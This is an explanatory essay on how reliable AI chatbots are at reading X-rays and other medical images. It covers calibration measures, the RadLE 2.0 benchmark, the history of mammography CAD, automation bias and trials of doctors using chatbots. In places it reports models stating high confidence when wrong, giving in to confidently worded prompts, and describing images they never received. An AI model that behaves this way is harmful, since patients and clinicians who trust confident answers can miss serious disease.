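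| | Clinic: 545 of 1,000 abnormal | Worried parents: 20 of 1,000 abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECGs flagged | 261 | 10 |
| Abnormal ECGs missed | 284 | 10 |
| False alarms | 106 | 228 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 71% | 4% |
| Chance that an all-clear is right | 55% | 99% |

Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate (0.479 ÷ 0.233) gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of an abnormality. At the clinic the odds were already better than even, so doubling them makes an abnormality likely. Among the worried parents the odds start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 24.

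The 99% is less reassuring than it looks because 98% of these children were healthy to begin with, and the chatbot missed half of the rest. Gemini 3 would miss 4 of the 20 sick children but raise about 620 false alarms. In the actual study, Gemini 3 flagged all 22 children with dangerous heart rhythms and 169 of the other 242.

Chatbots could be even less accurate when worried parents use them, since abnormalities in children without symptoms may be milder and harder to detect. A chatbot could do somewhat better by asking why the child had an ECG, because a child who fainted during a race is much more likely to have a heart problem than one who needed the test to join a school team.

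## Whether a chatbot's confidence shows when it is wrong

An error rate is an average over many readings, so the patient on Friday evening can't use it to know whether her own reading is correct. Leaving responsibility with her makes sense only if she can tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. A chatbot that misread one X-ray in four could still be fairly safe if it expressed doubt about those X-rays and confidence about the rest. She could then go to an emergency department if the answer was doubtful and otherwise wait until Monday.

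A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read directly in open models. It can also state its confidence as a percentage when asked, but that figure may not match the internal probability. Most patients see neither number, only wording such as "consistent with pneumonia", which could mean 55% or 95%.

### Measuring calibration

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives a formal definition of perfect calibration:

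E[s | p = x] = x, for every x from 0 to 1

Here p is the stated confidence, s is how correct the answer is (0 for wrong, 1 for right), and E is the average.

No real system satisfies this exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. They group the answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then weight each gap by the group's share of the answers and add up the results. The total is the expected calibration error:

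ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the number in all groups.

In this invented example, a chatbot says whether each of 200 chest X-rays shows pneumonia.

| Stated confidence | Readings | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
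| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error is 11.5 percentage points. The chatbot is overconfident in every group, most of all when its stated confidence is close to 100%.

### Answering only some of the questions

A developer could make this chatbot abstain when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective answering. If it answers all 200 questions, it is right 72% of the time. If it declines the 40 questions in the 60% group, it answers 80% of the questions and is right on 76% of those. If it answers only the 95% group, it answers half the questions and is right on 80% of those.

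The trade depends on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. A chatbot that gave 72% confidence to all 200 readings and got 72% of them right would have a calibration error of zero, but that number would not help anyone decide which readings to trust. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The invented chatbot scores 0.62.

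If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, a chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right is above k ÷ (k + 1). That threshold is 50% when the harm and good are equal, and 90% when the harm is nine times as great. The invented chatbot appears to exceed the 90% threshold on half of the X-rays, but it is right on only 80% of those, so it should have answered none of them.

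Good average calibration can also hide dangerous overconfidence about a particular finding. Suppose another chatbot gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, for a calibration error of zero. It gets 894 of the 980 answers about common findings right (91%), but only 6 of the 20 about collapsed lungs (30%). That failure rate is realistic, since the models in Wang and Li's chest X-ray test missed collapsed lungs about as often. To find such a problem, testers have to check calibration separately for each finding, with enough cases of each. With 6 right out of 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

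### RadLE 2.0

In the first Radiology's Last Exam, Datta and colleagues told the chatbots not to express uncertainty. In the same lab's second version, RadLE 2.0 (2026), the models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists.

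RadLE 2.0 gives 10 points for a right answer given with high confidence, deducts 10 for a wrong one given with high confidence, and gives zero for "I don't know". The maximum score is 2,000. A reader who answered every case with high confidence and got half of them right would score zero. Many older tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing cannot lower the score.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who always claimed full confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and about 69% of the time to match Claude Fable 5. Other models led on the lab's other measures.

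| Measure | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (the main score) | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy alone | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Readiness to hand over uncertain cases | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists. It got more cases right than Claude Fable 5 but had a lower main score, so its confidence must have been a poorer guide to its accuracy. The handover measure combines how reliable a model's answers are, what share of cases it answers itself, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Including the share stops a model from winning by refusing every case.

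Meta had recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's rate of invented answers nearly in half, because the model now declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5 invented more answers than its predecessor despite having wider knowledge. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The research team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

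The scoring rule has a weakness if gains and losses are also equal at the lower confidence levels. A model that is right 60% of the time would then score best, on average, by always claiming full confidence instead of reporting 60%. The rule would favor declining to answer only when the chance of being right is below 50%, which is too low a threshold for a patient deciding whether to stay at home with a possible collapsed lung. The lab plans to add newer models and has announced a full paper that will analyze the types of error.

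### Stated confidence in medical answers

Madrid, Diehl and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty*, gave OpenAI models 541 questions from the German medical board examination of spring 2023 and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 91% |
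| GPT-4 | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins | 91% | 92% |

GPT-4 with plug-ins gave a stated confidence of 92% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong, so a student could not have used the number to find its 48 mistakes. On average, it still looks almost perfectly calibrated. It looks better than GPT-3.5 on this measure because it was more accurate, while its stated confidence was nearly the same. On a harder exam, GPT-4 might well have been as overconfident as GPT-3.5 was on this one.

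Naderi and colleagues found a similar pattern across 48 models answering 300 gastroenterology questions. Even the best-calibrated models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had AUROCs of about 0.6, close to that of the invented chatbot above. Confidence stayed high whether a question was easy or hard.

Those were older models answering written questions, but images do not seem to make models more cautious. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested three families of open models on medical image questions. Larger models were still overconfident, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or a stated confidence did not fix this. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Seven gave a confidence, and each one's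 average confidence on its wrong answers was between 81% and 98%. The calibration error of those built on language models ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, at least twice that of the invented chatbot. Neither study covers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so RadLE 2.0 is better evidence about the products most patients use.

A model's answer can also reflect the confidence of the person asking. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a study in which confidently worded prompts swayed models' answers to radiology questions. Biased prompts had the largest effect on questions that came with images. One of the researchers thinks training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing, so models treat authoritative wording as a sign of correctness. Countermeasures reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. If the emergency doctor writes "I'm fairly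 sure there's no bleed, can you confirm?", the chatbot may agree partly because she sounded sure.

A chatbot can also express doubt by listing alternative diagnoses. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that models tested on 29 case descriptions gave too few alternatives to their final diagnosis. A patient who reads only "probably a chest infection" can't tell that a collapsed lung was also possible.

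Clinicians can also be confident when they are wrong. The Hebrew news article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (ynet, 2026) reports an Israeli study in which clinicians reading difficult X-rays were right only about 37% of the time but highly confident. A doctor's certainty is therefore an imperfect standard too, although the radiologists in RadLE 2.0 beat every model on the score that penalised confident mistakes.

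### Correcting the numbers

Developers can correct a model's average calibration with little computation by using temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number, T, before converting them into probabilities. They choose T by trying different values on cases with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, T = 2 lowers a probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to about 81% (4.4 to 1).

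Setting T = 2 for the invented chatbot lowers its stated confidences from 95%, 80% and 60% to 81%, 67% and 55%. The real accuracies were 80%, 70% and 55%, so the calibration error falls from 11.5 points to 1.7. But the order of the readings by confidence doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.62, and abstaining on the least certain cases gives the same accuracy as before the adjustment.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open-weight models were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. One temperature setting removed most of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Declining to answer helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

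The same study tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The sets met their guarantee in every setting, but they were informative only when the model was accurate. Sets that contain four of five possible answers can meet a 90% guarantee and still be nearly useless. The guarantee is also an average across all cases, so a method could miss most collapsed lungs and still meet it. Both methods depend on test cases that resemble the real users. A temperature chosen with hospital patients could be badly wrong for healthy people worried about an X-ray.

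*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that trains a model to write a confidence score for a whole report or for each sentence. The model earns a reward when its score matches an outside assessment of the text. A doctor could then check the least certain sentences first. However, the assessment may be based on similarity to a reference report. If the radiologist who wrote that report missed a tumour, the training would reward the model for confidently leaving it out too.

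Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes models that can abstain on individual findings. Such a model can rule out fluid around the lungs while leaving pneumonia for a radiologist to assess. It abstains when its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers, exceeds a set limit. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when each answer has a probability of 50% and about 0.29 bits when one has a probability of 95%. The method cut classification errors by up to a third, but it requires a radiologist to assess the findings the model abstains on, which a patient at home doesn't have.

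### Answers that do not depend on the image

A chatbot may give a confident answer that is based very little on the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often describe images they were never given, and two studies from June 2026 look for the same fault when an image is provided.

Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. If the first showed pneumonia, the second did not, so a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. The medical model LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whatever the image. Three better models repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap, when those answers were wrong. Models caught obvious mismatches more easily. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, one model, Gemma, usually replied that it could not answer because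 there was no chest.

The team also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as evidence for a finding. Between 18% and 34% of the three models' correct answers changed. The answers that stayed the same had higher average confidence than the ones that changed (94% versus 82% for one model, Qwen3-VL). High confidence therefore did not show that the model had relied on the marked area.

The unchanged answers were not necessarily guesses. Two radiologists read some of the same blacked-out images, and one of them changed only 13% of her correct answers, because signs of disease often remained outside the box. An answer may stay the same, and deserve high confidence, because the disease is obvious across the whole lung.

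*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the image before the user sees an answer. The detector uses a separate model that measures how well an image matches text. It divides the image into patches and compares them with the question at successive layers of the network. When the image contains relevant evidence, the match should grow stronger in the later layers.

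The test used 19,004 pairs of images and questions, only some of them medical. In a quarter of the pairs, the image matched the question. The rest had a black image, a different kind of image, or another image of the same kind, such as a different patient's X-ray. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often the system answered when it should have refused.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 |
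|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 76% | 97% |
| Prompt that also asks whether the image fits the question | 15% | 24% |
| Separate detector alone | 10% | 10% |
| Detector combined with the model's own check | 8% | 9% |

Much of the improvement comes from asking the model whether the image fits. The detector reduces failures further, and the full system adds only about 6% to the response time. But the system also refuses some good images. The detector alone classified 83.5% of the pairs correctly and, based on its errors, may have rejected as many as 36% of the suitable ones.

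The detector was weakest on chest X-rays. In one large set, its main score did no better than chance at telling the right patient's X-ray from someone else's. When the researchers left that set out of training, the full system let through about a third of the unsuitable images. The method could therefore catch a failed upload on Friday evening, but probably not a hospital website's release of the wrong patient's X-ray. Miah and colleagues also note that the method tests whether an image is relevant, not whether the answer is correct.

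### A fixed threshold for one task

Software authorised for one task usually avoids much of this difficulty. It computes a score for a particular finding and flags every scan that scores above a fixed threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so the maker chooses a threshold and measures sensitivity and specificity at that setting. The FDA's public summaries usually give the results. A specialist who receives an alert from Viz.ai's stroke software can judge it by the program's measured sensitivity and specificity rather than by its tone.

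Some newer products also estimate their reliability on each scan. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammogram program that does this, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. The negative predictive value would be higher in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer than it must have been in this study.

A general chatbot has no fixed threshold for calling a finding worrying. It may call the same finding "worrying" in one conversation and "probably harmless" in another, because the wording of the question can change the answer. A company could set and publish a threshold for a single question, such as whether a head CT shows a bleed, but doing so for every finding would run into the same problem as seeking separate approval for every use.

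## Whether clinicians catch the machine's mistakes

If a chatbot sounds equally sure of its right and wrong readings, the user has to tell them apart. Off-label use relies on doctors to do this kind of checking, and defenders of the maker's stated purpose trust doctors who use chatbots to do the same. Radiologists have tested that trust the longest. Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image, entered American breast screening in 1998.

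### A second look

The FDA approved the first such system for mammograms, the ImageChecker, in June of that year. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes a computer that marks regions of a routine mammogram and brings them to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. A competitor, Second Look, won approval in January 2002. The FDA's summary of its evidence, which Innolitics reproduces, sets out the order of work:

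1. The radiologist reads the films in the usual way and decides whether the woman needs further tests.
2. She then looks at a printout on which rectangles mark possible clusters of tiny calcium deposits and ellipses mark possible masses.
3. She goes back to the films and examines each marked place again.

If the printout has no marks, the clinician does not need to look at the films again. She must base her decision on the films, never on the printout.

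In principle, this order makes the software harmless to anyone with cancer. A woman gets further tests if the radiologist calls for them at the first reading or after taking a second look at a mark. The software can therefore add recalls, including unnecessary ones, but cannot remove any. The FDA's summary states that when radiologists use the software "as labeled", the risk of missing a lesion is no higher than without it.

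The evidence behind the approval was weaker than this reasoning. For one study, the company gathered 377 mammograms that radiologists had called normal or benign in the two years before the women were diagnosed with cancer. When three radiologists read them again, at least one spotted the cancer in 177. The software marked 62.7% of those. The company calculated that, with the marks, radiologists would have ordered tests for at least 80 of the women, cutting missed cancers by at least 26%. But no radiologist had used the marks to find these cancers. The company estimated how often radiologists would act on a mark from how many of the three readers had spotted the cancer without the software.

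In another study, ten radiologists read 3,946 new mammograms, first without the software's printout and then with it. They recommended further work-up for 657 women (16.6%) before seeing the printout and for 20 more afterwards (17.2% in total). The same radiologists had worked up only 13.3% of their patients in earlier months, so taking part in a study may have changed their reading more than the software did.

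### Ordinary clinics

Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, and the country was soon spending more than $400 million a year on it.

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium is a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries, so its researchers could see what happened to the patients. In 2007 they reported on 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities installed the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, and the table compares those seven before and after installation. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth of abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and some cases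 never become dangerous.

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| – invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| – ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD turned out to have cancer. The fall in specificity and the 20% rise in biopsies were too large to explain that way. The researchers estimated that the software led radiologists to recall about 157 women, and to send 15 of them for biopsy, for each additional cancer found, which might be only a ductal carcinoma in situ.

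The share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. In Second Look's pre-approval study, the work-up rate rose by half a percentage point. The products and clinics differed, but the researchers in the earlier study had also made sure that radiologists read in the order the label specified.

The consortium's study has clear limits. Seven facilities chose to buy the system, and something else may have changed there at the same time. Their radiologists were also learning to use an early version on film. In 2015 the consortium's researchers therefore published a larger study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms.

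Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD, though they found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ with it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. The 2015 study found neither the extra false alarms nor the sign of a benefit seen in the earlier study, and it did not count biopsies.

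The study's most worrying result concerns the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, often because only some of their clinics had it. They found 89.6% of cancers without the software and 83.3% with it. The researchers advised caution, since this was a subgroup and only 12% of these radiologists' mammograms were read without CAD. Clinics may also have saved CAD for harder cases. Still, CAD could only add recalls, so the radiologists should not have found a smaller share of cancers with it.

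CAD had produced better results on test sets. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* had 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer a previous screening had missed. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 sets, up from 32.2%. All 19 also recalled more healthy women, and the overall false recall rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. That trade-off looks reasonable when a quarter of the women have cancer, but much less so in ordinary screening, where about five in 1,000 do. Seven extra false recalls per 100 healthy women would mean about 70 for every 1,000 women screened, to find less than one more cancer.

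### How the reading order slipped

If the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists is real, either they did not follow the labelled order or the software affected their first reading. A radiologist who expects the software's marks may search less carefully the first time.

Neither consortium study recorded the order in which radiologists worked, so the evidence of drift is indirect. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) reports that radiologists blamed high recall rates on misuse of CAD. Technology also made the order easier to break, since Second Look's marks came on a sheet of paper in the patient's folder, whereas a digital workstation can show CAD marks at a click.

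Some of the change was in the products themselves. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for a later system describes software that finds up to five suspicious densities in a three-dimensional mammogram and blends them into a two-dimensional picture for the radiologist to read. She therefore sees the software's findings as soon as she sees the breast. The summary warns that the blended areas may hide other areas. In 2020 the FDA moved the ImageChecker to a lower risk class, and the rule for such products now describes software that directs attention to parts of an image "during interpretation". Makers must specify a reading protocol and show that the device helps readers who follow it, but radiologists and their employers decide whether to follow it.

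### Missing marks and false marks

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong warning despite evidence against it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested whether readers miss cancers that the software fails to mark. Twenty British film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output beside them, and nineteen others judged the same films without it. Half the sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software had failed on about half of the cancers, an unusually large share. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked properly. They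 seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. The test set exaggerates how often this would happen in a clinic, because it included so many software failures.

The team later examined 5,839 reports on 59 cancer cases from an earlier trial to see which spot on the film had prompted each decision. Some readers had called back a woman with cancer because of the wrong spot. Marks made readers more likely to notice a lesion, and false marks made harmless features look more like cancer. Alberdi told AuntMinnieEurope that a CAD mark is supposed to mean "look at this feature", not that the feature may be cancer, but readers did not distinguish between the two.

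Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also studied errors of commission, and compared radiologists by experience. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers had written but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

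| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers gave the right grade more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too alarming. Only five of the radiologists counted as very experienced, and the answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

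These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a tool must be before it helps. If a reader scores *a* when the suggestion is right, *b* when it is wrong and *u* when working alone, the tool raises her accuracy only if the share of correct suggestions is above

(u − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose an inexperienced and a very experienced radiologist would each grade 70% of such mammograms correctly alone. To improve on that, the tool would have to be right more than 83% of the time for the inexperienced reader and more than 67% of the time for the experienced one. Beginners would probably score lower alone, so the tool could help them at a somewhat lower accuracy, but it would still need to be nearly always right for a reader who accepts nearly all of its answers.

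### Giving the machine too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays to assess, sometimes with an AI program's estimated probabilities and sometimes with the patient's history. The program was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists. On average, the patient's history improved their assessments, but the program's estimates did not.

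Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader, who would multiply her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the program's warning. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 16. The odds become 16 to 4, or 80%. The study found that radiologists changed their estimates less than this, as if the program's evidence were weaker than it was. For example, a radiologist who treated the warning as if its ratio were 4 would end at 50%.

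The radiologists also erred in the other direction by treating the program's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If the radiologist and the program are both reacting to one faint line at the edge of the lung, she learns little from the warning. Its proper ratio might be 2, which gives about 33%, so even her cautious estimate of 50% would be too high. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the program, and rarely to both.

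CAD's history shows how clinicians can get into the habit of ignoring a machine's marks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CAD has little effect on radiologists' diagnoses*, research from 2012 found that radiologists had failed to recognise a correct computer mark in 70% of missed cancers. This is understandable, since radiologists who dismiss thousands of marks a month will sometimes dismiss a correct one. Even on optimistic assumptions, the software would place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for every cancer it found that the radiologist would have missed.

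The two tendencies are compatible. Dratsch's readers saw a complete answer from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas CAD users saw weak hints that were nearly always wrong. People probably decide how much weight to give a tool from their recent experience with it, which may have little to do with its accuracy on the current case.

### A trial of a fixed procedure

The best evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to an AI-supported one. According to Lund University, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings. The radiologists still decided whom to recall.

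*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because software can raise that number by finding growths that would never have harmed anyone.

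| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| – invasive | 75 women | 89 women |
| – larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 women | 48 women |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial found about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, in two groups of roughly 53,000 women each, a difference that could easily be chance. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported procedure was no more than 20% worse, not that it was better. News reports still treated the result as a reduction, and ecancer wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

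The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. The next screening round would have caught some of the remaining extra cancers anyway, and others may have been slow-growing cancers that did not need to be found. Even so, the AI-supported procedure matched two radiologists on missed cancers and false alarms with much less reading, which matters where radiologists are scarce.

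The Swedish team tested a complete procedure that fixed which mammograms got a second reader, what the software showed and who made the decision. A 2008 randomised trial, which Madden Yee (2008) reported for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, had also fixed its procedure in advance. It found that one reader with the older kind of CAD matched two readers without it. The procedure may therefore explain part of MASAI's success, but MASAI's software was also far better than the ImageChecker, and the trial does not separate the two effects. MASAI also does not show that AI would help a single radiologist in the United States, where double reading is uncommon.

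### Doctors with chatbots

Most trials of chatbots with doctors have used written cases, which hold all the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. Gottlieb cited *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Fifty physicians worked through up to six cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also consult GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The group with GPT-4 scored 76% and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Like Agarwal's radiologists, the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that scored higher on its own.

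Lack of training seemed a likely explanation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of 60 licensed physicians who had first learned how to use language models and check their output. Those with access to GPT-4o scored about 71%, and those without it about 43%. Training can evidently teach doctors to use a good answer.

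Training clinicians to use AI does not reliably teach them to reject a bad recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

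The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

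The trial had no group working without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not protect these doctors from deliberately planted errors. Real errors may be easier to spot if they are clumsy, or harder if they resemble doctors' own mistakes.

*From tool to teammate*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a different way for doctors and a chatbot to work together. The clinician and a customised GPT model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a comparison that set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the model's opinion before forming their own and scored 85%, while others gave their own first and scored 82%. Clinicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75%,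 and the model alone scored 90%.

The order made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the reasoning behind CAD's label. But a model that scores 90% makes few errors that could mislead a reader. Going first protects clinicians from such errors, so the benefit should appear in trials like the one in Pakistan, where the machine is often wrong.

### Displayed confidence and explanations

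Designers often try to help clinicians catch errors by showing how confident the machine is or why it reached its answer. Showing confidence can help only if it is lower when the machine is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's estimates improved radiologists' assessments when the program was confident and worsened them when it was unsure. Even an accurate report of uncertainty may therefore mislead a clinician who does not know how to use it. With general chatbots, stated confidence also differs little between right and wrong answers.

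In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to work out why hospital patients were struggling to breathe, using the record and a chest X-ray. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. The biased model sometimes highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but showing clinicians the highlighting only reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

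Unlike the study in Pakistan, this one measured how clinicians performed alone, so the effects of good and bad advice can be compared. Bad advice lowered their performance about four times as much as good advice raised it. At those rates, a tool would have to give at least four good answers for each bad one to avoid making clinicians worse overall.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 220 physicians in which the type of explanation mattered mainly when the AI was right. In those cases, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time when shown the relevant area of a chest X-ray highlighted, and 85.3% of the time when shown similar past cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Highlighting made correct advice more convincing but gave physicians little help in rejecting wrong advice.

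Written reasoning may work better. In a controlled experiment with written radiology cases, doctors found and corrected more of a language model's errors when it explained how it had reached its diagnosis. Doctors can check each step and spot mistakes, such as a symptom the patient does not have. The benefit is less certain for images, because Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can write detailed reasoning about an X-ray it never received.

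### Whether the errors cancel or compound

People who want a human in the loop usually assume that two imperfect readers catch each other's mistakes. Suppose that, working alone, the emergency doctor would miss 10% of brain bleeds and the chatbot would miss 20%. If their errors were unrelated and she acted whenever either of them spotted a bleed, together they would miss only 2%.

Her misses depend on what the chatbot tells her, though. With *c* as the chatbot's miss rate, the share of bleeds that get past both is

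(1 − c) × (her miss rate when it warns her) + c × (her miss rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a clinician misses 10% of bleeds on her own and a chatbot flags 80% of all bleeds. If a warning cuts her miss rate to 3% and a false all-clear raises it to 40%, she misses 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 40%, or 10.4%, when she uses the chatbot, which is slightly worse than working alone. The result depends almost entirely on her miss rate after a false all-clear, and the chatbot helps her only if that rate is below 38%. The rate is pushed up because faint bleeds are hard for both readers and because a reassuring answer gives her a reason to stop looking.

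Experiments so far have usually found that doctors and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In Everett's trial, a carefully designed comparison brought the clinicians close to the model's score but not above it. Such results raise the question in the title of Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), which lists studies in which language models did better than doctors at diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease.

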